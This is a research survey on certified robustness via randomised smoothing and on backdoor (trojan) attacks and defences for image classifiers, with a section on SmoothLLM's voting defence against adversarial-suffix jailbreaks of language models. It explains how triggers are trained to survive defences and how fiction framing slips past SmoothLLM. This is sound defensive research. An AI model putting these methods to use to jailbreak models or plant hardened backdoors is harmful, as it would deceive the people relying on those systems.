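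They tried two training losses. The pixel loss measures the denoised image's pixel error against the clean image, and the stability loss measures whether the classifier gives both images the same label. Training with the stability loss produced strange artefacts in the denoised images but higher certified accuracy. On ImageNet they trained with the pixel loss and then fine-tuned with the stability loss, which raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 4 to 33 per cent. When they treated the classifier as a black box and trained the denoiser on substitute models, certified accuracy still reached 31 per cent. They also applied the method to four commercial image-recognition services, using 100 noisy copies per image.

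### Diffusion models as denoisers

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise in many steps, and learns to do so from training images with different amounts of Gaussian noise. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, saw that this made existing diffusion models suitable for denoised smoothing without any further training. At step *t*, a diffusion model expects an image of the form

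$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\mathcal{N}(0,I)$$

where $\alpha_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the noise grows. The defender looks for the step at which $(1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t=\sigma^2$, multiplies the noisy copy by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$, has the model estimate the clean image in one go, and classifies the result.

Denoising in the model's usual many small steps made the pictures sharper but less faithful. Each step adds a little fresh noise and the model fills in details, which sometimes belong to a different class. A single step also takes much less computation, which matters when every image needs thousands of copies. A newer sampler that adds no fresh noise beat the single step but needed about 35 times as many model evaluations. Part of the diffusion model's advantage over earlier denoisers came from training on many noise levels. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, a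 classifier got 72 per cent of images right after a standard diffusion model denoised them, but 60 per cent when the denoiser had trained on that noise level alone.

Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet results show both the ceiling on the radius and the price of noise. They used 10,000 copies per image.

| σ | Largest possible *R* | Accuracy at radius 0 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 | At 2.0 | At 3.0 |
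|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 3.20 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros appear because 10,000 votes cannot certify that radius at that noise level for any classifier. They do not mean that attacks succeed on every image.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

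Denoising is never perfect, and the error left in the picture can mislead the classifier. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, fine-tuned the classifier on the hardest cases. They took random noise, adjusted it with a gradient step so that the denoised image would confuse the classifier more, and trained on the result. Their ImageNet figures are the highest here at every radius:

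| Method | Clean accuracy | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 2.0 | At 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, noise training | 67% | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Salman and colleagues, trained denoiser | 60% | 33% | 14% | – | – |
| Carlini and colleagues, diffusion model | 83% | 71% | 54% | 30% | 13% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, diffusion model and fine-tuning | 79% | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

(Clean accuracy is for the version used at a radius of 0.5.) The last row comes from 100 test images, so the 74 per cent has a margin of error of about plus or minus 9 points, and the lead over Carlini and colleagues at that radius could easily be chance. The gains at larger radii look more reliable. On CIFAR-10, Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 54.6 per cent at a radius of 0.75 and 46.6 per cent at 1.0. At 0.25 and 0.5, the best results of Carlini and colleagues are higher, at 79.3 and 65.5 per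 cent, though their classifier learned from many more images.

Another approach chooses σ separately for each image, since some images tolerate more noise than others. However, an attacker could change the image slightly so that the system picks a different σ. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proved that the certificate remains valid if σ stays constant within the certified radius. Its method chooses σ with a second smoothed classifier, which certifies its own choice, and takes the smaller of the two radii. On CIFAR-10, at radii from 0.5 to 1.0, this raised certified accuracy by 16 to 20 per cent, in relative terms, over earlier methods that varied the noise. It took about 60 per cent more computation than ordinary smoothing.

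The main rival to randomised smoothing is the Lipschitz network, which is built so that its output can never change faster than its input. It gives a certified radius from a single pass, without sampling or smoothing's 0.1 per cent chance of error. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) counts these networks and randomised smoothing as the two leading methods for L2. Lipschitz networks used to be small and did poorly on ImageNet, but *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled one to between one and two billion parameters and improved certified accuracy at a radius of 1 by up to 8 per cent over earlier Lipschitz models. Unlike smoothing, this method can't protect a model that somebody else has already trained.

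### The cost of many votes

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. At that rate, as *RRISE* points out, the 50,000 images of the validation set would take over 1,500 GPU-hours. Prediction alone took 0.15 seconds per image with 100 noisy copies and reached 65 per cent accuracy at σ = 0.25, but it gives no certified radius.

Several groups have tried to avoid the sampling. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the votes and calibrates its predictions on held-out data. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) approximate the network near the image by a linear function and work out from one pass how the noise would affect its output. They report speed-ups of up to 494 times on small devices. However, their confidence bound applies to votes drawn from the approximation, so the certificate's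 reliability depends on how closely those votes match the real ones.

Lipschitz bounds have a clear advantage when compute is limited. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) compares the two kinds of certificate on the same Lipschitz network, which labels every pixel of an image. Smoothing needed more than 1,000 noisy copies to do better than the Lipschitz bound, which was over 2,000 times faster for the same certified robustness. Smoothing can also use a more accurate, unconstrained network, which this comparison does not cover.

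### L-infinity budgets and patches

A change of ε to each of *d* values has an L2 length of $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, so an L2 radius of *R* guarantees an L-infinity radius of only $R/\sqrt{d}$. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 votes, the largest L2 radius is 1.91. This guarantees an L-infinity radius of 8.8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image but only 1.25/255 on a 224×224 colour image, which has 150,528 values. To cover an L-infinity budget of 2/255 on ImageNet, a defender needs an L2 radius of 3.04, just beyond the last column of the table above.

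Other kinds of noise do not solve this. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that, for a wide class of noise distributions, the largest certifiable $L_p$ radius shrinks at least as fast as $1/d^{1/2-1/p}$ for $p > 2$. For L-infinity this is $1/\sqrt{d}$, the same rate as converting from L2 gives. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) derives a similar limit for every smoothing method that uses only the probability of the correct class. Methods that use more information about the base classifier might exceed this limit, but one that did so was about 100 times slower.

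The barrier is not absolute, because σ can increase with image size. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4×4 block of a 224×224 image shrinks it to 56×56 and divides the noise by four, so the large image should remain about as recognisable with four times the σ. The certified L2 radius then also grows fourfold, which keeps the L-infinity radius constant. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) uses an earlier bound, which limits the L2 radius to $5/\sqrt{d}$ times a typical length of the noise vector. For Gaussian noise that length is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so the limit is about 5σ in any dimension and also grows with σ.

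Patches are a harder problem. Cohen and colleagues note that a radius of 1.0 allows one value to change by 255 levels, ten values by 80 or a hundred values by 25. An opaque 3×3 patch can change an image by an L2 distance of up to 5.2, and certifying that radius would require a noise level σ of at least 1.36, even with 100,000 unanimous votes. An opaque 20×20 sticker can change it by up to 34.6, which would require σ of about 9, when the whole range from black to white is 1.

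### SmoothLLM: voting over altered prompts

Robey and colleagues adapted the idea to language models in a defence called SmoothLLM. It targets jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer a request it should refuse. In particular, it targets those that end in an adversarial suffix, a string of often meaningless characters that the attacker has computed. SmoothLLM makes *N* copies of the prompt, randomly changes a few per cent of the characters in each, and runs the model on every copy. A separate classifier judges whether each response shows that the model was jailbroken, and SmoothLLM returns a response that matches the majority verdict.

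The method relies on the premise that adversarial suffixes are brittle. If random edits break the suffix in 80 per cent of copies, the attack still succeeds against a single altered copy one time in five, but against a majority vote over 11 copies it succeeds only about 1.2 per cent of the time. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that altering the suffix at least halved the attack success rate at nearly every level of change tested. With random character swaps and more than six copies, SmoothLLM reduced the rate to below 1 per cent on both language models tested.

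SmoothLLM also has a formal guarantee, but of a weaker kind than the one for images. It assumes that the suffix is "*k*-unstable": the jailbreak fails for every suffix that differs from it in at least *k* characters. Taken literally, this assumption is violated if even one other suffix that is different enough also works. A defender can't check the assumption for an attack that nobody has seen yet, whereas the image certificate requires only that the change be small. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces the assumption with a probabilistic one, and *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) proposes a successor and analyses how often such voting succeeds.

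Later evaluations have concentrated on attacks that fall outside the assumption that an adversarial string is brittle. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) audits SmoothLLM and five other prompt-side defences against semantic attacks, which work through the meaning of the words. A harmful request framed as fiction is still readable after a few random edits, so most of the copies may carry the same attack.

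## TrojanZoo: the three defences tested against eight trojan attacks

Pang and colleagues used TrojanZoo to test versions of randomised smoothing, feature squeezing and MagNet's manifold projection against the same trojan models. Smoothing lowered the attack success rate by at most half a percentage point against seven of the eight attacks. Manifold projection did much better against some attacks but lowered clean accuracy by about 11 points. Both results depend heavily on the settings, which were very mild for smoothing.

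### The models and the attacks

The main comparison uses CIFAR-10 and a ResNet18 network, which classified 95.4 per cent of clean images correctly before any attack. Pang and colleagues made ten trojan models for each attack and tested each model on 100 pairs of images, one clean and one with the trigger. The attacks' success rates without a defence suggest that the trigger was an opaque 3×3 patch, which they specify for some of their other tests. The eight attacks were:

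- BadNet, the attack of Gu and colleagues, fixes the trigger in advance and trains the model to respond to it.
- TrojanNN fixes the trigger's shape and position, then picks a pattern that activates neurons clean images rarely use.
- Reflection Backdoor uses the reflection of another picture as the trigger.
- Targeted Backdoor, from Chen and colleagues, places the trigger at random in each training image, so that it works anywhere.
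- Latent Backdoor ties the trigger to the model's internal representation of the target class, so that the attack survives later fine-tuning.
- Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor (ESB) leaves the original network alone and adds a small module that overwrites the prediction when it recognises the trigger.
- Adversarial Backdoor Embedding (ABE) trains the model to represent trigger inputs and clean inputs alike, which makes them hard to tell apart.
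- Input-Model Co-optimisation (IMC) adjusts the trigger and the model together.

In this comparison the attacker did not adapt any of them to the three defences.

Two of the defences differ from their originals. Pang and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues' feature squeezing as the source of Down-Upsampling, which shrinks the image and enlarges it again, but none of the original squeezers resized images. TrojanZoo therefore tests only the general idea of coarsening an image. It also leaves out the comparison between predictions on the raw and squeezed images, which was the main point of feature squeezing. The projection defence keeps MagNet's reformer but drops its detectors.

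### How much attack success fell

The last three columns give the fall in attack success, in percentage points.

| Attack | Success, no defence | Smoothing | Down-Upsampling | Manifold projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 93.3% | 0.5 | 2.2 | 6.0 |
| TrojanNN | 99.9% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 37.4 |
| Reflection Backdoor | 99.8% | 0.0 | 5.4 | 78.6 |
| Targeted Backdoor | 96.7% | 0.3 | 67.8 | 11.0 |
| Latent Backdoor | 100% | 0.0 | 4.1 | 42.6 |
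| ESB | 100% | 89.1 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
| ABE | 95.3% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.6 |
| IMC | 100% | 0.0 | 0.2 | 16.0 |

An attack would succeed about 10 per cent of the time by chance, so a defence that cuts its success rate from 100 to 10 per cent has defeated it completely. All three defences came close to that against ESB. ESB's added module has to recognise the exact trigger pattern, and even noise too faint to notice stopped it from doing so.

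Projection is the best of the three defences on average, but it is unreliable. With projection applied, the attack success rate was 21 per cent for Reflection Backdoor, about 60 per cent for TrojanNN and Latent Backdoor, and 84 to 91 per cent for the other four attacks. BadNet, the simplest attack in the list, was hardly affected.

The triggers also can't be ranked from fragile to sturdy, because the order depends on the defence. Targeted Backdoor lost 68 points to resizing and only 11 to projection, while Reflection Backdoor lost 5 to resizing and 79 to projection. Resizing did the most damage to Targeted Backdoor, which is a little surprising because the attacker had trained that trigger to work anywhere in the picture. Evidently a trigger can tolerate being moved without tolerating blur. One possible reason is that Targeted Backdoor was a weak attack to begin with. When Pang and colleagues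 made the patch 80 per cent transparent, its success fell to 11.5 per cent, compared with 72.4 per cent for BadNet.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, found the same unevenness with 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths. Trojan models kept giving the planted answer for triggered images under some corruptions but quickly lost it under others, whereas their accuracy on clean images fell at a similar rate under most corruptions. The detector they built on this difference records the strength at which each corruption first changes the prediction and flags the image if those strengths vary widely. A good result against one trigger is therefore weak evidence that a defence using one fixed transformation will work against another.

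### The price in clean accuracy

Pang and colleagues conclude that defences of this kind involve a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. The averages below leave out the ESB attack and include two defences that change the model instead of the input. Fine-pruning removes neurons that clean images rarely activate, then briefly retrains the model. Adversarial retraining trains the model further on adversarial examples.

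| Defence | Average fall in attack success | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 0.2 points | 0.3–0.6 points |
| Down-Upsampling | 11.5 points | 4.0–4.9 points |
| Manifold projection | 28.0 points | 10.8–11.9 points |
| Fine-pruning | 62.2 points | 0–0.4 points |
| Adversarial retraining | 87.7 points | 10.4–11.4 points |

Down-Upsampling's average reduction in attack success comes almost entirely from Targeted Backdoor, and without that attack it is 2.1 points. Against BadNet, Down-Upsampling lowered attack success by 2.2 points and clean accuracy by 4.5. It also lowered clean accuracy more than attack success against TrojanNN, Latent Backdoor, ABE and IMC, though for Latent Backdoor the difference is tiny. Projection did the same against BadNet and ABE. In these cases, the defences damaged the image content at least as much as the trigger.

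*REFINE* (2025) reports that making a transformation stronger lowers attack success but also damages useful features of the image, because they are hard to separate from the trigger at the pixel level.

Adversarial retraining lowers accuracy about as much as projection does and removes nearly all of the attack's success. A user who can change only the inputs can't use it, though, and it worked less well for other researchers. In *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (2020), Cheng, Liu and colleagues trained trojan models further on adversarial examples, and an ordinary patch trigger still worked at least 99 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs.

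### How strong the defences were

TrojanZoo's smoothing adds noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.01 to 100 copies of the input and averages the predictions. The noise typically shifts a pixel value by two or three brightness levels out of 255. An opaque 3×3 patch can change an image by some 350 times the largest radius that noise this weak can certify, so the proof behind randomised smoothing was irrelevant to the test. The small loss of clean accuracy also suggests that the defence was mild. If noise hardly changes the predictions on clean images, there is little reason to expect it to change them on trigger inputs.

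Down-Upsampling used a ratio of 0.95, which shrinks a 32-pixel image to about 30 pixels and a 3-pixel patch to about 2.8. Enlarging the image again blurs the edges of the patch but leaves most of its centre.

TrojanZoo tested projection more seriously, though with only one autoencoder design. Pang and colleagues trained the autoencoder with noise of standard deviation 0.1, four times what Meng and Chen had used for CIFAR-10. That may be why projection lowered clean accuracy by about 11 points here and by fewer than 4 in the MagNet paper.

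The results show that light noise and light resizing fail against most of these triggers, even when the attacker has not prepared for them. They don't show whether heavier versions would also fail. Salman and colleagues found that an ordinary classifier performs poorly on noisy inputs, so a defender can't simply add more noise.

### What stronger noise does

Cheng and colleagues smoothed trojan traffic-sign models with much more noise. At the highest noise level, accuracy on clean images was 49 per cent for a model with a patch trigger and 39 per cent for one with a colour-filter trigger, yet both attacks still succeeded on about 90 per cent of images containing the trigger. A third model, whose trigger gave the whole image a sunset look, was 73 per cent accurate on clean images, and the attack succeeded 93 per cent of the time.

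The noise levels in this experiment are uncertain. Cheng and colleagues list σ from 0.05 to 0.5, but report a certified radius of 0.763 at σ = 0.1. If σ is the standard deviation, that is twice the largest radius possible even with 100,000 unanimous votes. However, they call σ a variance. If they meant that literally, the standard deviations were between 0.22 and 0.71, and the reported radii would be possible.

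*Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (Sun and Kolter, 2023) gives cleaner evidence. Sun and Kolter smoothed two trojan ImageNet classifiers, one with a nine-pixel trigger and the other with a single-pixel trigger. They smoothed each with noise alone and with a diffusion model that removed the noise before classification. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success.

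| σ | Nine pixels, noise only | Nine pixels, denoised | One pixel, noise only | One pixel, denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69%, 99% | 69%, 99% | 68%, 80% | 68%, 80% |
| 0.12 | 33%, 100% | 66%, 99% | 30%, 90% | 66%, 59% |
| 0.25 | 3%, 95% | 63%, 88% | 2%, 88% | 62%, 22% |
| 0.5 | 0%, 40% | 58%, 2% | 0%, 82% | 57%, 4% |
| 1.0 | 0%, 5% | 47%, 0% | 0%, 97% | 48%, 0% |

With noise alone at σ = 0.12, the classifiers lost more than half of their clean accuracy and the triggers worked at least as well as before. The high success rates further down those columns are weaker evidence that the triggers work, because a classifier with almost no clean accuracy may be putting nearly every noisy image into one class. If that is the attacker's class, the attack counts as successful even when the trigger has no effect.

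The results in the denoised columns are much better for a defender. At σ = 0.5, both triggers nearly stopped working, though clean accuracy fell by about 11 points. So TrojanZoo's near-zero figures for smoothing at σ = 0.01 do not apply to strong noise followed by a good denoiser.

This success may be limited to tiny triggers in large images. Nine pixels are a far smaller part of a 224×224 image than of a 32×32 one, and larger images tolerate more noise. In a third model, which had only two classes, a 30×30 trigger patch succeeded 54 per cent of the time without smoothing and between 48 and 64 per cent with noise and denoising. Sun and Kolter also do not report how often the model classified the cleaned trigger inputs correctly.

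The denoiser seems to provide most of the protection. Sun and Kolter trained another model with a 10×10 block of random noise as its trigger. With the diffusion model as the denoiser, the attack's success rate fell to zero at the lowest noise level, but with noise alone the trigger remained highly effective. The trigger seems to be just the kind of noise that a denoiser learns to remove.

### Why noise can protect a trigger

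*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) points out that smoothing only helps if the model labels most of the input's neighbourhood correctly. An attacker who trained the model can make it mislabel the whole neighbourhood, so that the majority vote returns the attacker's chosen label.

Whether this happens in practice was not obvious. A trigger input still looks like its original class, so one might expect it to sit in a small pocket of the attacker's class, surrounded by correct answers. Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Smoothing*, tested this by adding noise to an input 250 times and calculating the entropy of the resulting predictions:

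$$W_\sigma(x)=-\sum_k p_k(x)\,\log p_k(x)$$

$p_k(x)$ is the share of the noisy copies that the model puts in class *k*. *W* is zero if all 250 copies get the same label, and about 0.5 if 200 get one label and 50 another.

They found that images with a working trigger had smooth surroundings, the opposite of a pocket. At low noise levels, *W* was close to zero for these images and clearly higher for clean images and for images with a pattern that the model had never learned. *W* also tended to be lower for triggers that worked better. The correlation between average *W* and the trigger's success was −0.77 across 17 CIFAR-10 networks and −0.58 across 79 pairs of trigger and target class on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures.

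A test that compared the spread of *W* in two batches of images separated working triggers from unlearned ones almost perfectly. The area under its ROC curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect test) was 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on Fashion-MNIST. These figures are for batches, so they don't show that *W* can be used to identify a single trigger input.

The CIFAR-10 result probably overstates the contrast. Grosse and colleagues stopped training early, at about 60 per cent accuracy, to avoid overfitting. If a model has low confidence on many clean images, its predictions for them will change under noise more often than those of a well-trained model.

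They also tried universal adversarial perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a model with no trojan on many images. On CIFAR-10 the same test gave an area of 0.05, because these patterns made the predictions less stable than on clean images. On Fashion-MNIST it gave 0.56, little better than guessing. Grosse and colleagues call these results inconclusive. The CIFAR-10 figure does fit the idea that noise disrupts adversarial perturbations more than triggers.

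However, stability under noise does not prove that a network has a trojan. Grosse and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small pattern that makes a network assign every image to the same class. Even on clean networks, it found patterns that succeeded every time and were as stable as real triggers.

When a trigger still works under noise, smoothing is worse than a defence that does nothing. The certified radius grows as more of the noisy copies agree, so the smoothed model may certify the attacker's answer with a larger radius than a correct one. At the highest noise level Cheng and colleagues used, the certified radii were larger for trigger inputs than for clean images on all three models, for example 0.247 against 0.175 for the patch. At the next level down, clean images had the larger radii.

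### Recovering a trigger with smoothing

Sun and Kolter used this stability in SmoothInv, a method that tries to reconstruct the trigger from a suspect model and one clean image. Ordinary gradient attacks tend to produce patterns that look like static. A smoothed model has more meaningful gradients, because features that vanish under noise contribute little to its output. If the trigger survives the noise, it should be among the features that remain.

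SmoothInv averages the model's class probabilities over noisy copies of the image, with or without a denoiser, to get a smoothed model *G*. It then searches for a change *p* that makes *G* output a suspected target class *t*:

$$\min_{\|p\|_2\le\epsilon}\; -\log G(x+p)_t$$

Sun and Kolter ran 400 steps of gradient descent with 40 noisy copies per step, although 10 copies were usually enough. To test a recovered pattern, they added it to other images and counted how often the original, unsmoothed model output the target class.

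| Trojan model | True trigger | SmoothInv, noise only | SmoothInv, denoised | Same search, no smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygon trigger | 100% | 88% | 72% | 36% |
| 30×30 patch | 54% | 88% | 83% | 54% |
| Nine pixels | 99% | 99.5% | 92% | 84% |
| One pixel | 80% | 99.5% | 94% | 85% |

Three older recovery methods, given the same single image, reached at most 43 per cent. The SmoothInv figures are somewhat inflated, because Sun and Kolter kept the best of eight combinations of noise level and budget for each starting image. The budgets were also larger than the smallest triggers, so it isn't surprising that some recovered patterns worked better than the real ones. Still, the patterns for the nine-pixel and one-pixel models appeared in the top left of the picture, where the attacker had put the trigger.

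The defender doesn't need to know the target class in advance. A pattern that SmoothInv builds for an ordinary class rarely works on other images, so a class whose pattern does transfer is probably the attacker's target. The method works only on patch triggers, and Sun and Kolter say it does not work on triggers that warp the image or apply a photographic filter.

An attacker could try to hide a trigger by training the model to answer correctly when noise is added to an input containing it. When Sun and Kolter tested this on the nine-pixel model, the trigger's success rate fell from 99 to 93 per cent without smoothing, and from 95 to 60 per cent with noise of σ = 0.25. SmoothInv still recovered a pattern that worked 89 per cent of the time. The attacker seems to face a trade-off, since a trigger that is harder to recover through smoothing is also easier to disable with it.

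### Optimising the trigger and the model together

IMC, which Pang and colleagues introduced in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, was one of the attacks that the three defences affected least. Most trojan attacks fix the trigger before training the model, but IMC alternates between improving the trigger for the current model and improving the model for the current trigger.

The two changes reinforce each other. On a set of skin-cancer images, the researchers allowed about a fifth of the input change that a purely adversarial attack needs, and about a fifth of the side effects of pure poisoning. One change alone gave the attacker's class an average confidence of about 0.25, and the other alone gave about 0.4. Together they raised it above 0.8.

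A simplified geometric argument helps to explain this. Suppose that an image lies at a distance *h* from a flat class boundary. To misclassify it without altering it, a poisoned model has to push the boundary out in a bump of height *h*, and any ordinary image inside the bump changes class as well. If the attacker first moves the image a fraction *z* of the way to the boundary, the bump only needs a height of (1 − *z*)*h*. Pang and colleagues model the bump as a cap cut from a sphere in *d* dimensions. For a shallow cap on a sphere of fixed size, the volume changes by a factor of roughly

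$$(1-z)^{(d+1)/2}$$

With *d* = 50, which they use as an example, moving the image a tenth of the way removes about 93 per cent of the volume and most of the side effects with it. Real class boundaries are less regular, but the experiments showed a similarly disproportionate gain.

The trigger can be very faint because the attacker also alters the model to respond to it. In the TrojanZoo experiments, IMC succeeded every time with a 3×3 patch at 80 per cent transparency. At 90 per cent transparency, a version of BadNet that optimised the trigger and the model together beat the version with a fixed trigger by more than 60 points.

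Defences that look only at the input can miss attacks that mainly change the model. *A Tale of Evil Twins* also tested smoothing and manifold projection as detectors, on a subset of ImageNet. As the attacker moved more of the change from the model to the input, projection's detection rate rose from 17 to 53 per cent and smoothing's from 16 to 47 per cent. The detection rate of a third detector, which looked for distortions in the model, fell from 63 to 44 per cent. When the attacker changed only the model, the image was unaltered, so projection's 17 per cent can only be false alarms.

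For TrojanZoo, Pang and colleagues then adapted the IMC attack to manifold projection. The attacker trained an autoencoder to stand in for the defender's, much as Carlini and Wagner had done against MagNet, and optimised the attack on images that had already passed through it. The resulting trigger survives cleaning. With a 6×6 patch, the adapted attack's success rate was about 80 percentage points higher than that of ordinary IMC against the same defence. The gain was greater for larger triggers.

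That 80-point gain is possible only if ordinary IMC succeeded at most 20 per cent of the time, but in the main comparison it succeeded 84 per cent of the time after projection. The trigger sizes probably differed between the two experiments, and Pang and colleagues give no other explanation. They did not adapt an attack to smoothing or Down-Upsampling, which ordinary IMC had already defeated almost completely.

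### Which premise failed

All three defences rely on the attacked image still resembling the original. An image with the opaque patch clearly does, since the patch covers 9 of 1,024 pixels and leaves the rest unchanged. A person or a classifier without the trojan could normally still classify the image correctly, because the remaining pixels contain the information that the defences were meant to recover.

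The assumption that triggers are brittle mostly failed. The exception was ESB, the only attack whose trigger is brittle by design, and all three defences reduced its success rate almost to chance. The other models had learned their triggers from many examples, and most of those triggers survived transformations strong enough to change some predictions on clean images. Gu and colleagues had expected triggers to persist in this way.

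Smoothing also depends on a stronger assumption than resemblance, that the clean and triggered images have the same class boundaries around them. This assumption failed too. Grosse and colleagues found that adding a working trigger moves an image into a region where the attacker's class dominates, however similar the two images look.

But brittleness is a matter of degree. Strong noise with a diffusion denoiser broke Sun and Kolter's two smallest triggers and preserved most of the clean accuracy, whereas TrojanZoo's gentle noise broke only ESB. It is fairer to say that the defences need a transformation that destroys the trigger while leaving the picture recognisable. The TrojanZoo settings test this properly only for projection, where the results varied by attack even before the attacker adapted.

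### Later comparisons

Researchers still use smoothing to test new trojan attacks. Khan (2026), in *BadImplant*, applies it to graph classifiers by adding Gaussian noise to each node's features. For images, the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) finds that early attempts to certify models against patch triggers with variants of smoothing had limited practical coverage of more complex trojans.

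Papers on cleaning inputs that contain triggers now largely use other baselines. *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with five defences proposed for triggers: ShrinkPad, which shrinks the image and pads it at random; BDMAE, which masks suspicious regions and fills them in; and ZIP, DataElixir and SampDetox, which use diffusion models.

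## Flips, blurs and learned filters built against triggers

TrojanZoo's Down-Upsampling left the corner patch in place and hardly affected BadNets. Moving the patch weakens the attack much more. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) trained CIFAR-10 models with BadNets, using a 3×3 square of black and grey pixels in the bottom right corner as the trigger. When they moved the square by two or three pixels at test time, the attack success rate fell from 100 per cent to below 50.

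Making the trigger's grey pixels darker than in training also sharply reduced the attack's success, but making them brighter had no effect. Li and colleagues call a trigger static if it has the same pattern and position in training and at test time. Most attacks at the time used static triggers.

### Moving the trigger

A user doesn't know where the trigger is, so Li and colleagues transform the entire image. They either flip it left to right or use ShrinkPad, which shrinks it by a few pixels and places it at a random position on a black background of the original size. A 32×32 image shrunk by 4 pixels can go in 25 positions, and only one of them keeps a trigger from the bottom right corner in that corner. Neither transformation needs clean data, extra training or access to the model's parameters.

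They tested both against three attacks on two kinds of network. Besides BadNets, they used a blended attack, which makes the patch 80 per cent transparent, and a label-consistent attack, which poisons only images that already belong to the attacker's class, so that the labels look right to anyone who checks them. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 96 to 100 per cent of the time. ShrinkPad with 4 pixels reduced this to between 1.5 and 4.8 per cent. Flipping reduced it to about 1 per cent for BadNets and the blended attack but had no effect on the label-consistent attack, which had a symmetrical trigger. (These success rates leave out images from the attacker's own class, so a trigger with no effect scores close to zero, not 10 per cent.)

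Flipping lowered clean accuracy by less than 1 point, and ShrinkPad lowered it by 2.5 to 4.3 points. Flipping reduces clean accuracy only slightly on CIFAR-10 because a mirrored photograph of a deer still looks natural. It would be a poor choice for traffic signs, where left and right can carry meaning.

Transformations that left the trigger in place barely reduced attack success. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 20/255 lowered a BadNets model's clean accuracy to 36 per cent, but the attack still succeeded every time. Random changes of hue, contrast, brightness or saturation left every attack's success rate above 92 per cent. These results agree with TrojanZoo's findings on smoothing.

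The two studies got different results with autoencoders. The autoencoder that Li and colleagues ran for comparison reduced the success rate of BadNets to between 2 and 3 per cent, whereas TrojanZoo's left it at 87 per cent. The autoencoders and training settings differed, so neither result is strong evidence about autoencoders in general.

### Training the trigger to survive

An attacker can prepare for these defences by transforming the poisoned images during training. Let $T_\theta$ be a random flip followed by a random ShrinkPad, with θ standing for the random choices. Alongside the usual loss on clean images, the attacker minimises

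$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f(T_\theta(x_i\oplus r)),\,t\big)$$

over the parameters of the model *f*. In practice the attacker draws one random transformation per image. This is the idea behind EOT, except that the attacker adjusts the model instead of the pixels. The table gives Li and colleagues' attack success rates for a ResNet-34 network.

| Attack | No defence | Flip | ShrinkPad, 2 pixels | ShrinkPad, 4 pixels |
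|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 0.8% | 14.9% | 1.5% |
| BadNets, prepared | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended | 100% | 0.8% | 18.2% | 1.8% |
| Blended, prepared | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Label-consistent | 98.7% | 98.8% | 24.2% | 4.8% |
| Label-consistent, prepared | 96.4% | 97.3% | 97.4% | 98.7% |

The preparation restored the attacks almost completely. Li and colleagues also ruled out the explanation that the models had learned to treat ShrinkPad's black border as a trigger. They tested this by transforming the clean training images as well, so that the border no longer distinguished the poisoned ones.

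A defender can respond by shrinking the image more than the attacker had planned for, which sharply reduced the attacks' success. But the attacker can also train for a wider range of shrinking without visibly weakening BadNets or the blended attack. Only the label-consistent attack became weaker, probably because it had too few poisoned images to teach the model so many variations. Each extra pixel of shrinking also lowers clean accuracy, so the attacker seems to have the advantage.

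In a follow-up, *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) printed CIFAR-10 images containing the trigger and photographed them from different distances. The ordinary BadNets model failed to respond to the trigger, while the prepared model put every photograph shown in the paper into the attacker's class. They give no success rate, but the result suggests that an attacker who wants to use a real sticker already has a reason to train the model to handle changes in the trigger's position and size, which also defeats ShrinkPad.

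### Cutting the trigger out and repainting

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) describes a different defence, which should work wherever the trigger is. A trigger that overrides everything else in the picture must have a large influence on the prediction, so the defence looks for the most influential region, removes it and paints in a replacement.

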